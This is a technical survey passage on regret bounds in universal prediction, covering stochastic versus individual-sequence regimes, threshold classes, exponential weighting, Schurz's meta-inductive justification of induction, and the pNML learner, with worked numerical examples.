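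- In the PAC regime (for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory), Φ contains every source that draws outcomes independently from a single distribution. The value is $F_n^{\mathrm{PAC}}$.
- In the individual setting, Φ contains every distribution, including those that produce one particular sequence with certainty. The average drops out, and the value is $\Gamma_n = \min_q \max_{y^n} R(q, y^n) = \ln S_n$. An adversary who studies q before picking the sequence belongs here.

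A larger Φ gives the opponent more choice, so the value can't fall. If the models treat outcomes as independent, as coin-flip models do, then $C_n \le F_n^{\mathrm{PAC}} \le \Gamma_n$. A bound that holds for a given predictor on every sequence also holds on average under any source, because a comparator fixed in advance never beats the best model in hindsight.

The converse fails, as two coin tosses show. Against the class of all coins, NML gives 00 and 11 probability 2/5 each, and 01 and 10 probability 1/10 each. The minimax predictor for the stochastic regime gives the first two 8/17 each and the other two 1/34 each. Their regrets against the best coin in hindsight are, in bits:

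| Sequence | NML | Minimax predictor for the stochastic regime |
|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 01 or 10 | 1.32 | 3.09 |

For any coin, the second predictor's average regret against that coin is at most 1.09 bits, so it beats NML by the standard of the stochastic regime. But with a fair coin, half of all runs produce 01 or 10, where its regret is 3.09 bits. The average is still 1.09 bits because the predictor does 0.91 bits better than the fair coin on 00 and 11.

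### The redundancy-capacity theorem

The stochastic value has a second interpretation. Suppose someone draws θ from a prior π and then generates the data from $p_\theta$. The mutual information $I(\theta; Y^n)$ measures how much the data reveal about θ on average. The redundancy-capacity theorem equates the minimax regret with the largest value this information can take:

$$C_n = \max_\pi I(\theta; Y^n).$$

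The right-hand side is the capacity of the channel from θ to the data. For a fixed prior π, the mixture with weights π has the smallest average regret, which is exactly $I(\theta; Y^n)$. No predictor's worst-case regret can be below that average, so every prior gives a lower bound on $C_n$. The theorem adds that the mixture whose prior maximizes the information has worst-case regret equal to the largest of these bounds. Feder and Polyanskiy credit a general version to Kemperman (1974) and its use in prediction to Gallager, Ryabko, and Davisson and Leon-Garcia, who published between 1979 and 1980.

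For two tosses, the maximizing prior puts weight 15/34 on a coin that always shows 0, 15/34 on a coin that always shows 1, and 2/17 on the fair coin. Mixing the three gives the probabilities 8/17 and 1/34 used above. The prior would be an odd description of anyone's beliefs about coins. It favours the two coins that are easiest to tell apart from the data, because a forecaster's regret comes from models that are distinguishable.

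### Smooth classes: generality costs a constant

For smooth classes with k parameters, both $C_n$ and $\Gamma_n$ grow as (k/2) ln n, and only the constants differ. Feder and Polyanskiy give the constants for Gaussian models with known variance 1 and a k-dimensional mean in a bounded region. Individual-sequence regret exceeds stochastic regret by k/2 nats, up to a vanishing term. For a single mean between −10 and 10 and 100 observations, their formulas give about 3.9 nats in the stochastic setting and 4.4 in the individual-sequence setting. At 1,000 observations, the k/2 difference is about a seventh of the leading term.

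Their main result is that the PAC value for this class equals the stochastic value, up to a vanishing term. Allowing every distribution therefore barely increases the regret, as long as the draws are independent. They attribute the remaining gap between the PAC and individual settings to the comparator. In the PAC setting, the comparator's θ must be chosen before the data are drawn, whereas in the individual setting it is fitted to the sequence that occurred. If θ may also be chosen after the data are drawn in the stochastic setting, the regret there rises to $\Gamma_n$ too. Two published bounds can therefore differ by k/2 nats even when the data are equally hard to predict.

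NML and the Jeffreys mixture both miss the PAC value slightly because of heavy tails. Suppose the mean must lie between −b and b, and each of n outcomes is almost always 0 but has a probability of $1/(4b^2n^2)$ of being 2bn or −2bn. The variance is 1. About once in $4b^2 n$ sequences, one extreme outcome moves the sample mean to 2b or −2b, outside the allowed range, and the regret increases by an amount proportional to n. By Feder and Polyanskiy's formulas, this adds an eighth of a nat to the average regret of either predictor. They remove this excess by mixing a slightly adjusted NML with a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution, and the resulting predictor attains both the PAC and the individual-sequence values in the limit. The excess hardly matters in practice, but it shows that a predictor can be minimax on arbitrary sequences without being minimax on independent draws.

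Misspecification usually adds little regret, because when the source is far from every model in the class, the comparator predicts badly too. Suppose the best model loses 0.01 nats per symbol more than the true distribution would. Over 1,000 symbols this excess reaches 10 nats, which are subtracted from the regret, so an opponent trying to maximize regret gains most from sources very close to the class. Feder and Polyanskiy prove that if the regret against the allowed sources themselves grows more slowly than the sequence length n, the misspecified regret lies between the stochastic regret of the class and that of a slightly enlarged class. An analyst can then build an ordinary predictor for the enlarged class and use it on misspecified data.

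This reassurance does not extend to predictors that, like ERM, fit one model and forecast with it. Feder and Polyanskiy cite a result of Grünwald and de Rooij for one-parameter exponential families, which shows that forecasting each outcome with the maximum-likelihood model for the past gives a regret of about (c/2) ln n, where c is the variance of the data divided by the variance under the best model. For example, if a Poisson model, whose variance equals its mean, is used for counts whose variance is three times their mean, the leading term over 1,000 counts is 10.4 nats, compared with 3.5 for NML. Later work showed that no other rule for picking a model from the class improves the rate. This limit does not apply to mixtures, because their forecasts are generally not members of the class.

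### A class that random data can teach and an adversary cannot

Allowing arbitrary data can increase regret substantially when each outcome comes with an input. At each step the forecaster sees an input x, assigns probabilities to its label y, and then sees the label. For some classes of models, the increase is small. In *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022) prove that classes with d parameters and a bounded second derivative of the log-probability have regret of at most about (d/2) ln(T/d) over T rounds, plus a term proportional to d, even if an adversary picks the inputs. Logistic regression with bounded weights is one such class. If the models satisfy only a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast their predictions change with the parameters, the leading term of the bound doubles. With 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds,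 the leading terms are about 35 and 69 nats.

Threshold classifiers have no such smoothness. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model with threshold a labels every input up to a as 1 and every larger input as 0. Suppose first that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and some threshold produces the labels. The forecaster is unsure of a label only when the new input falls between the largest input labelled 1 so far and the smallest labelled 0. The new input is then the closest to the threshold on its side among all t inputs so far. There are at most two such inputs, one on each side, and each of the t inputs is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that round t is uncertain is at most 2/t. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to fewer than 20 uncertain rounds on average. A forecaster who gives each label probability one half in those rounds and is certain in all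 others loses at most about 14 nats on average.

An adversary can make every round uncertain. The first input is 1/2. As with plain bits, the adversary picks a label to which the forecaster gave probability one half or less. The next input is 3/4 if the label was 1 and 1/4 if it was 0, and the adversary keeps halving the interval where the threshold could still lie. The forecaster loses at least 0.69 nats each round, but some threshold fits every label and has zero loss, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 6,931 nats. Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty (2023) state the same contrast in *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* for thresholds with unknown label probabilities on each side. The regret is of order ln T for independent inputs and linear in T for adversarial ones.

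Adversarial labels cause this much regret only when the forecaster doesn't know which inputs will come next. If it knew all T inputs in advance, the thresholds could label them in only T + 1 ways, and a mixture over those labelings would have a regret of at most ln(T + 1), or 9.2 nats for 10,000 rounds. The adversary also needs to choose inputs with unlimited precision. Inputs stored to three decimals allow only about a thousand distinguishable thresholds, so the mixture bound is 6.9 nats for any number of rounds. Rounding limits regret less for classifiers with many input features, because they have far more distinguishable settings.

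The same example shows why Wu and colleagues' theorem requires smoothness. A logistic curve approaches a threshold as its slope grows, so the adversary's halving strategy also works against logistic regression if the weights are unbounded.

### Why the chain rule fails with inputs

Without inputs, a distribution over whole sequences is equivalent to a rule for forecasting the next symbol. The chain rule of probability factors the distribution into the probability of each symbol given the earlier ones, which is how NML for a known length becomes a sequential forecaster. When labels come with inputs, however, the conditional probabilities of the early labels can depend on inputs that have not yet arrived.

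NML's forecast of the first label depends on the second input, as two rounds of the threshold class show. Suppose the first input is 0.5. If the second is 0.25, the possible label pairs are 11, 01 and 00. NML gives each a probability of 1/3, so the first label is 1 with probability 1/3. If the second input is 0.75, the possible pairs are 11, 10 and 00, and the first label is 1 with probability 2/3. A forecaster who knows both inputs in advance has a minimax regret of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If an adversary instead picks the second input after seeing the first label, choosing 0.75 after a 1 and 0.25 after a 0, all four pairs are possible and the regret rises to ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

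*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* turns this calculation into a general theorem. A *context tree* specifies the next input after every possible string of past labels, as the adversary's rule did above. The contextual Shtarkov sum for a tree **x** adds up, over all label sequences, the highest probability that any model gives to the labels on the inputs that the tree would produce along the way:

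$$S_T(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{y^T} \max_\theta\, p_\theta\big(y^T \mid \mathbf{x}(y^T)\big).$$

The minimax regret is the logarithm of the largest such sum over all trees. For thresholds, the halving tree gives a sum of $2^T$, while any fixed list of inputs gives at most $T + 1$.

The matching predictor is contextual NML. In each round, the forecaster computes, for each possible label, the largest contextual Shtarkov sum that any tree for the remaining rounds could produce if that label occurred. It then assigns each label a probability proportional to its sum. In the two-round example, the sums for the two possible first labels are equal, so each label gets probability one half. Without inputs, the rule reduces to NML.

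Contextual NML is mainly a benchmark, because the forecaster has to search over all possible trees of inputs, and with two labels and 20 rounds each tree contains about a million inputs. The theorem is more useful for bounding regret. If N predictors are enough to match every model to within α in every round, on any tree, the regret for two labels is at most T ln(1 + 2α) + ln N. For 1,000 rounds and α = 0.001, the approximation adds about 2 nats to the bound. But the number of predictors needed does not determine the minimax regret. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* describes two classes, both based on linear functions in high dimension, that need sets of about the same size, while their regrets grow as $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

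### Smoothed adversaries

Bhatt and colleagues weaken the adversary by restricting how it chooses inputs, while still letting it choose any labels. They fix a base distribution over inputs, such as the uniform one. In each round, the adversary chooses a new input distribution, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The only restriction is that no region may receive more than 1/σ times its base probability. With σ = 1, the inputs must follow the base distribution. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate them on any region that holds 1% of the base probability.

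The proof replaces the adversary with a pool of random inputs. For each round, draw k inputs from the base distribution. It is possible to arrange the draws so that the adversary's input is among them with probability at least $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$. Apart from rare failures, the adversary only picks inputs from a pool of kT, and the forecaster may as well know the pool. Bhatt and colleagues obtain

$$R_T(\sigma) \le R_T^{\text{pool}}(kT) + T^2 (1-\sigma)^k,$$

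where $R_T^{\text{pool}}(kT)$ is the minimax regret when the adversary must choose from a known pool of that size. Thresholds can label a pool of kT inputs in only kT + 1 ways. For 10,000 rounds, σ = 0.01 and k = 1,850, the bound comes to less than 18 nats, compared with at least 6,931 for an unrestricted adversary.

More generally, the regret is of order d ln(T/σ) for a class of VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way (d = 1 for thresholds). A Bayesian mixture achieves this rate but may be impossible to compute for a large class. Bhatt and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only a maximum-likelihood fitting routine, but its guarantee is much weaker, with a regret of order $T^{4/5}\sqrt{d/\sigma}$. With d = 1 and σ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, this expression exceeds T until T reaches 100,000.

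The base distribution limits how useful the result is for unfamiliar inputs. If the base is the training distribution, the theorem does not cover inputs from regions where that distribution has zero probability, and many OOD inputs come from such regions. A uniform base over all possible images would include them, but real images occupy so little of that space that σ would be extremely small.

### Predictors that do better on easy data

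A worst-case guarantee need not mean worst-case performance on ordinary data. Exponential weighting over M experts, which some papers call Hedge, is an example. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, studied what happens when the losses are independent from round to round and the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap Δ. They let the learning rate fall over time as $2\sqrt{\ln M / t}$. This version keeps the bound $\sqrt{T \ln M}$ on every sequence, and under the gap condition its expected excess loss over the best expert is at most

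$$\frac{4 \ln M + 25}{\Delta},$$

however long the sequence. During roughly the first (ln M)/Δ² rounds, noise hides the best expert and the worst-case bound limits the damage. After that, the weights of the other experts shrink fast enough that their total further cost is finite.

With ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the new bound is 342. The worst-case bound is lower than that until about round 51,000 but reaches 1,517 after a million rounds, so the new bound is tighter only on long sequences. The forecaster doesn't need to know the gap or whether the data are random.

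Two close relatives of this algorithm lack the property. Mourtada and Gaïffas test them on an easy case in which one expert always has a loss of 0 and the others always have a loss of 1. With ten experts and a million rounds, the regret is at most 34 with the falling rate, at least 178 with a constant rate of $\sqrt{8 \ln M / T}$, and at least 89 with restarts that double the guessed number of rounds. So a falling rate is a better default than restarts when the number of rounds is unknown, and worth considering even when it is known.

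A forecaster with a falling learning rate still does poorly on some easy data. If several experts are nearly as good as the best one and make almost the same mistakes, the forecaster could safely shift weight between them quickly, but the falling rate makes it shift too slowly. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct cases where its regret grows as $\sqrt{T \ln M}$, while algorithms that tune the rate from the observed losses keep regret to order $\ln M$.

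### From a cumulative bound to one new prediction

*Online-to-batch conversion* turns a sequential predictor into a batch learner, which trains on a fixed data set and then predicts a new case. It runs the predictor through T training examples and keeps the forecasting rule the predictor had before each one. For a new input, the learner averages the forecasts of these T rules. If the training examples and the test case are independent draws from one distribution, each rule's expected loss on the test case equals its expected loss on the training example that came next. Because log loss is convex, the averaged forecast has a loss no greater than the average of the rules' losses. The expected excess loss over the best model in the class is therefore at most the cumulative regret divided by T.

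For example, the KT rule's regret on 1,000 binary outcomes is at most 5.8 bits, so the converted learner's expected excess is at most 0.0058 bits. The conversion is simple but loses a factor of about ln T. For stochastic data, *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) gives a minimax regret of about d/(2n) nats for a single prediction from n examples with d parameters, which is 0.0007 bits in this example. The paper also shows that the misspecified regret tends to the same value, and gives an iterative algorithm for computing it.

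The conversion relies on independence to equate test and training losses, so it gives no guarantee for a test case from another source. The individual setting has no distribution to average over, so Fogel and Feder average over the data set, using each of its N items once as the test case and the rest as training data. For outcomes with m possible values and no inputs, the minimax regret under this criterion is about (m − 1)/N, twice the value for stochastic data. Under mild conditions, classes of VC dimension d have a regret of at most about d (ln N)/N. This makes thresholds learnable on arbitrary data under this criterion, since the adversary can no longer exploit the order in which inputs arrive.

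### Average bounds and single runs

A bound on average regret can coexist with a large regret in the one run that a user observes. Frey and colleagues examine how large, for a random process and a loss between 0 and L. Their comparator is stronger than the best model in the class: it knows the true source P and makes the best possible prediction at each step. The learner acts on a mixture Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret per round is below

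$$2L\sqrt{\frac{D(P\|Q)}{T\,\delta}} + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $D(P\|Q)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the expected excess log loss of Q over P on the whole sequence. If P is one of 16 equally weighted models, the divergence is at most ln 16.

Suppose the loss counts mistakes and T = 10,000. The older bound on the average regret, from Merhav and Feder's survey, allows 1.2 extra mistakes per 100 predictions. The bound that holds with 95% probability allows 20, and the one for 99% allows 40. Frey and colleagues construct a process on which the regret is usually zero but occasionally close to one mistake per round, which proves that the factor $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ can't be improved without further assumptions. The regret may be much smaller on real processes. In 4,000 simulated runs of a two-state Markov chain with a memory of three steps, the upper quantiles of the regret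 also fell towards zero, though more slowly than the mean.

The theorem requires that the process does not react to the predictions. It also gives no advantage when the sequence is deterministic, because the average regret then equals the actual regret. A bound that holds for every sequence is guaranteed on each run, but it only limits loss relative to the best model in the class.

| Regime | Comparator | Kind of guarantee | What it does not cover |
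|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | The model that produced the data | Average regret of at most $C_n$ | Sources outside the class; the regret on a particular sequence |
| Misspecified | The best model for the source, fixed before the data | Average regret for every allowed source | Sources outside the allowed set; how high the best model's loss is |
| PAC | The best model for the source, fixed before the data | Average regret for any distribution of independent draws | Dependent outcomes; a source that changes |
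| Random process, high probability | The best forecaster who knows the source | Regret per round below a limit, except with probability δ | Processes that react to the forecasts |
| Smoothed inputs, arbitrary labels | The best model in hindsight | Average over inputs, worst case over labels | Inputs where the base distribution has no probability |
| Individual, without inputs | The best model in hindsight | Regret of at most $\Gamma_n$ on every sequence | Whether any model in the class predicts well |
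| Individual, with adversarial inputs | The best model in hindsight | Regret bound on every sequence of inputs and labels | Useful prediction for classes such as thresholds, where regret grows linearly |

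## What a regret bound justifies believing

An analyst can prove an individual-sequence regret bound before any data arrive, and no later data can falsify it. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has argued that such guarantees solve the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. However, a bound can guarantee little about accuracy, which matters when judging his argument.

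### Near-optimal and worse than a coin

Suppose a forecaster has 10 experts and has to guess 1,000 bits. Exponential weighting makes at most $\sqrt{500 \ln 10}$, or about 34, more expected mistakes than the best expert. If the best expert makes 480 mistakes, the guarantee is at most about 514 expected mistakes. Tossing a fair coin gives 500 expected mistakes on every sequence, as long as the bits are fixed before the tosses. So the guarantee for exponential weighting, a provably near-optimal method, is weaker here than the guarantee for tossing a coin, although the method may do better than its guarantee in practice.

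The guarantee beats the coin only if the best expert makes 466 mistakes or fewer. A longer sequence would also help if the expert kept the same 48% error rate, because the allowance for extra mistakes, now 34, grows only with the square root of the length. The guarantee would match the coin at about 2,900 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds it would be 4,907 mistakes against the coin's 5,000. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the expert to keep that rate.

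A score of 480 also does not show that the expert has any skill. If all ten experts guessed independently at random, the best of them would make about 476 mistakes on average. Regret is measured against an expert picked in hindsight, so that expert's lead may be luck.

A method is *reliable* if it predicts well in absolute terms, and *optimal relative to a pool* if it never does much worse than the best method in the pool. A regret bound guarantees only the second property.

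### From Reichenbach to meta-induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past success cannot justify induction, because the justification would itself assume that the future resembles the past. In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable and tried to prove it optimal instead. His rule was to predict that future frequencies will equal the observed ones. These predictions converge to an event's limiting frequency if it has one, and he argued that no method will succeed if it doesn't.

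Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the second half of the argument is wrong, because a sequence without a limiting frequency can still be perfectly predictable. An example is the sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, and so on. The share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every bit. Reichenbach also couldn't rule out that a clairvoyant might succeed where induction fails.

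Schurz's remedy is to apply induction to prediction methods as well as to events. *Object-induction* predicts events from past events. *Meta-induction* combines the predictions of all accessible methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. If one of ten methods is a clairvoyant who never errs, a meta-inductivist who uses exponential weighting makes at most 34 expected mistakes in 1,000 rounds. Schurz (2008) concludes in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* that meta-induction is approximately optimal among accessible methods in every possible world.

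The argument's a priori step is the regret theorem, which needs no facts about the world. Its empirical step is that object-induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz holds that this avoids Hume's circle, because a mathematical proof, rather than another track record, justifies trusting track records.

### Testing the a priori step

The mathematics is sound, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the method. The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever method currently leads, and an adversary can defeat it by repeatedly changing the leader. Schurz's early proposal weights each method by how far it has outperformed the meta-inductivist. Sterkenburg bounds its regret by $\sqrt{Kn}$ for K methods and n rounds, which is 100 mistakes in the example, compared with 34 for exponential weighting. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds,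 the bound for Schurz's proposal is 1,000 mistakes, which is useless because there are only 1,000 rounds, while the bound for exponential weighting is 59.

Sterkenburg also shows that long-run optimality is too weak a standard. A forecaster could predict arbitrarily for the first million rounds, then switch to exponential weighting and still match the best method in the limit, so long-run optimality would justify any forecast for tomorrow. The argument therefore requires bounds that hold at every finite length.

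The most serious dispute is about the pool of prediction methods. Arnold (2010) proves in *Can the Best-Alternative-Justification solve Hume's Problem?* that meta-induction can fail against infinitely many methods. One example is a pool that has, for every finite string of bits, a method that predicts it perfectly. Such a pool is too rich for any useful guarantee.

One reply is that people can only ever consider finitely many methods. Sterkenburg accepts that the pool of science and its actual rivals is finite. But people keep inventing methods, and a proof that covers only today's methods gives no assurance about those invented later. Sterkenburg (2019), in a sequel also titled *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool.

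*Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (Schurz, 2021) answers both critics by extending the theorem to cases where the number of methods grows without limit but more slowly than exponentially in time. The exponential-weighting bound suggests why the limit lies there. A new method can be treated as if it had copied the forecaster until it joined, so its own record counts only from then on. With M methods in total, the bound on regret per round is $\sqrt{\ln M/(2n)}$. If M equals n², the bound is 8.3 extra mistakes per 100 rounds after 1,000 rounds and 0.4 after a million. If the pool doubles every round, the bound stays at 59 per 100, which is a worse guarantee than the coin gives.

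Schurz also extends the result to infinite pools in which the number of groups of methods with equivalent predictions grows more slowly than linearly. In the pool with a perfect method for every string, this number doubles every round, so the extension doesn't apply.

Another way to handle an infinite list of methods is to give them unequal starting weights, like those used to mix Markov models of every order. The theorem still holds, but it is no longer neutral between methods, because somebody has to choose the order of the list and methods further down get a weaker guarantee. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights for a finite pool because they give the strongest guarantee that is the same for every method, but equal weights on an infinite pool can't add up to 1.

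### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved a family of *no-free-lunch theorems* that seem to contradict meta-induction. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) states the result as saying that all computable prediction algorithms have the same expected success under a uniform probability distribution over all possible worlds. For sequences of bits, a uniform distribution is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every forecaster is wrong half the time on average.

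A pool of two experts, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1, shows how the regret bound and the no-free-lunch theorem can both be true. Over 100 rounds, the regret bound guarantees that exponential weighting makes at most 5.9 more expected mistakes than "always 0" on any sequence. On the sequence of a hundred 1s, it makes at least 94 fewer. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the two methods make the same expected number of mistakes when averaged over all sequences, so exponential weighting's rare large gains exactly offset its frequent small losses.

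Schurz replies to the sceptical reading that the uniform distribution over sequences only looks neutral. In his lecture slides, *Meta-Induction* (2020), he calls the corresponding belief about frequencies "maximally dogmatic". Someone who holds it is certain in advance that the long-run share of 1s is one half, and no data can change this. After ten 1s in a row, they still give another 1 a probability of 1/2. Someone who considers all frequencies equally likely would use the add-one rule, which gives another 1 a probability of 11/12.

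Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems do not depend on a uniform prior because, loosely speaking, as many priors favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. But counting priors this way gives them equal weight, which arguably assumes a uniform distribution over priors. Wolpert also rejects the prior that is uniform over frequencies, on the grounds that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it.

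This disagreement over priors doesn't affect the regret bound, which doesn't use a prior. Wolpert does not dispute that meta-induction has a real advantage. He classes it as one of many "free lunches" that come from correlations between the errors of different algorithms, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms one at a time. The disagreement does affect any claim of reliability. Expecting a method to be right more often than a coin flip requires some reason to consider certain sequences more likely than others, and the bound doesn't provide one.

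### Testing the empirical step

Schurz's empirical premise, in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, is that in many fields some inductive method has been significantly more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not been true in any field. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, notes that the book devotes less than two of its 372 pages to this premise.

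Sterkenburg points out that favouring a method differs from following it. A meta-inductivist may give science more weight than any single rival and still side with the rivals when they agree. Suppose the pool contains science and nine rivals with identical records, and the forecaster uses exponential weighting tuned for 1,000 rounds. If science has made 10 fewer mistakes than each rival, it gets only 30% of the weight. If it has made 50 fewer, it gets 99%, and the forecaster's prediction is practically the same as science's. The argument therefore requires science to lead by a wide margin, which is a much stronger premise than Schurz's, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it holds.

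According to Sterkenburg, the argument justifies following science only "for now", even when the margin is wide. Science might start to fail, and meta-induction would then stop favoring it. In the example with a lead of 50, science would keep most of the weight through 33 consecutive rounds in which it alone was wrong, and would lose its majority in the 34th. The conclusion can therefore survive a run of failures, but it doesn't justify a permanent policy of using induction.

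One objection is that a method isn't justified just because its forecast matches a justified one, since a coin toss can agree with a careful analysis by accident. This is a problem for anyone trying to justify object-induction itself. It matters less to a forecaster who only has to act, because the forecaster can use the weighted prediction directly without separately justifying the method that has the most weight in it.

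Bakshi raises two further problems. The first is how to decide which methods count as inductive, since otherwise nobody can check their track record. Sterkenburg's solution is to treat scientific method as a single strategy, without describing it exactly, and compare it with rivals such as horoscopes. Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested using John Norton's theory of induction, in which local background facts make an inference good or bad. Bakshi objects that meta-induction relies entirely on track records, which play no role in Norton's theory. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Norton counts this as a good inference because a principle of crystallography supported it, even though the inference had no superior record of success at the time.

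The second problem is that past success does not single out one method. For any successful method, we can define another that makes the same predictions up to round 1,000 and the opposite ones afterwards. Both have the same record after 1,000 rounds, so a meta-inductivist who started them with equal weights still weights them equally. If they hold nearly all the weight, the prediction for round 1,001 is close to a coin toss. The regret bound still holds, because the meta-inductivist will gradually shift towards one of them if it goes on succeeding, but this takes further rounds. Schurz's 2021 paper extends the theorem to sequences of methods and applies the result to this puzzle, which goes back to Nelson Goodman. A similar difficulty arises when two trained classifiers agree on every labelled example but disagree on a new image. We can't tell from their records which one to believe, and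 if that image is the only test, there are no later rounds from which to find out.

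## From a sequence to a single test input

Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, adapted universal prediction to a single test input. The learner is given N labelled training examples and one test input x, all fixed, and only the test label y is unknown. The learner assigns a probability to every possible label and incurs the log loss on the true one, which an adversary may choose after seeing the probabilities. As with sequences, regret compares this loss with that of a reference.

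### Why the reference must also fit the training data

For sequences, the reference is the model that best fits the data to be predicted. The direct equivalent for a single test input would be a reference learner, which Fogel and Feder call a *genie*, that knows y and picks the model in the class that gives y the highest probability at x, but no learner can compete with it. If the class contains coins of every bias, the genie picks the one that always gives the outcome of the next toss, so its loss is zero and the learner's regret equals the learner's own loss. The learner minimizes its worst-case regret by giving each outcome probability ½, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Even ten million earlier tosses with seven million 1s would not reduce this worst-case regret, because the genie's choice depends only on the next toss.

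In general, the minimax regret against this genie is the logarithm of $\sum_y \max_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which does not depend on the training set. In *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026) find the same for longer test sequences. If the regret is the worst case over the training data, the test sequence and the source, having training data does not change its minimax value.

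Fogel and Feder therefore weaken the genie. In the version that Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, also uses, the genie knows the test label and must use a model from the class, but does not know which of the N + 1 examples is the test. It therefore chooses the model that fits all of them best:

$$\hat\theta(y) = \arg\max_\theta \; p_\theta(y \mid x) \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t).$$

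This is empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the training set plus the test example with its true label. The genie can still adapt to the test label, but the training data limit how much. If several models fit equally well but assign different probabilities to the test label y, the genie's loss is ambiguous. Fogel and Feder suggest averaging over the tied models or using whichever one a particular training procedure reaches.

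### The pNML learner

The minimax learner against this genie is predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML). It works as follows:

1. Add the test input to the training set with one of the possible labels, and refit the model.
2. Record the probability that the refitted model gives to that label at the test input.
3. Do the same for every other label, starting each time from the original training set.
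4. Divide the recorded probabilities by their sum.

In symbols,

$$q_{\mathrm{pNML}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\hat\theta(y')}(y' \mid x)}, \qquad \Gamma = \ln \sum_{y'} p_{\hat\theta(y')}(y' \mid x).$$

The proof is the same as for the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. If the true label is y, the genie gives it probability $p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y \mid x)$, so the regret of pNML is Γ whatever y is. Any other assignment of probabilities must give some label a lower probability than pNML does, and if that label is the true one, the regret exceeds Γ. So pNML is minimax, and the minimax regret is Γ, called the *pNML regret*. The learner can compute Γ before seeing the label.

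ERM's model maximizes the likelihood of the training set, while the refit for y maximizes the product of that likelihood and the probability of y. The refit must therefore give y at least as much probability as ERM does. It follows that the refitted probabilities add up to at least 1, so Γ is never negative, and that the log loss of pNML exceeds ERM's by at most Γ, whatever the label. Each of the m probabilities in the sum is at most 1, so Γ is at most ln m.

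Roos and Rissanen proposed the formula in 2008, before the genie was introduced, as a substitute for NML that takes less computation. *Misspecified Universal Learning* still gives pNML as the optimal predictor for this setting, but the definition is better taken from another source. The paper's printed formula doesn't show that the maximization includes the training data, and for independent outcomes a literal reading gives the unbeatable genie.

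### Seven 1s in ten tosses

Suppose ten tosses of a coin have given seven 1s. If the next toss is a 1, there are eight 1s in eleven tosses, and the refitted coin assigns probability 8/11 to a 1. If it is a 0, there are four 0s in eleven, and the refitted coin assigns probability 4/11 to a 0. These two probabilities sum to 12/11, and dividing each by that sum gives 8/12 for a 1 and 4/12 for a 0. This is Laplace's add-one rule, and the regret is ln(12/11), or 0.087 nats.

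| Data | Next toss | Refit | ERM | pNML | Regret of ERM | Regret of pNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 1s in ten | 1 | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.038 | 0.087 |
| Seven 1s in ten | 0 | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.087 |
| Ten 1s in ten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Ten 1s in ten | 0 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.083 | infinite | 0.087 |

ERM does slightly better when the likelier outcome occurs and worse when it doesn't. After n tosses, pNML's regret is always ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)), however many of them were 1s. The tosses have no inputs to distinguish one test from another, so the regret depends only on n.

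NML for a sequence of eleven tosses would assign a probability of 0.682 to a 1 on the last toss, compared with 0.667 under pNML, because NML normalizes the likelihood of all eleven tosses and pNML normalizes only the probability of the last one.

### High regret near a boundary

When each label comes with an input, the regret differs from one test input to the next. Fogel and Feder illustrate this with a threshold model that assigns label 1 a probability of $p_1$ for inputs up to $b$ and $p_2$ for inputs above $b$, where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $b$ are free parameters. Suppose the ten training inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The first five have label 1 and the others have label 0.

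| Test input | Refitted probability of a 1 | Refitted probability of a 0 | pNML regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.15 |

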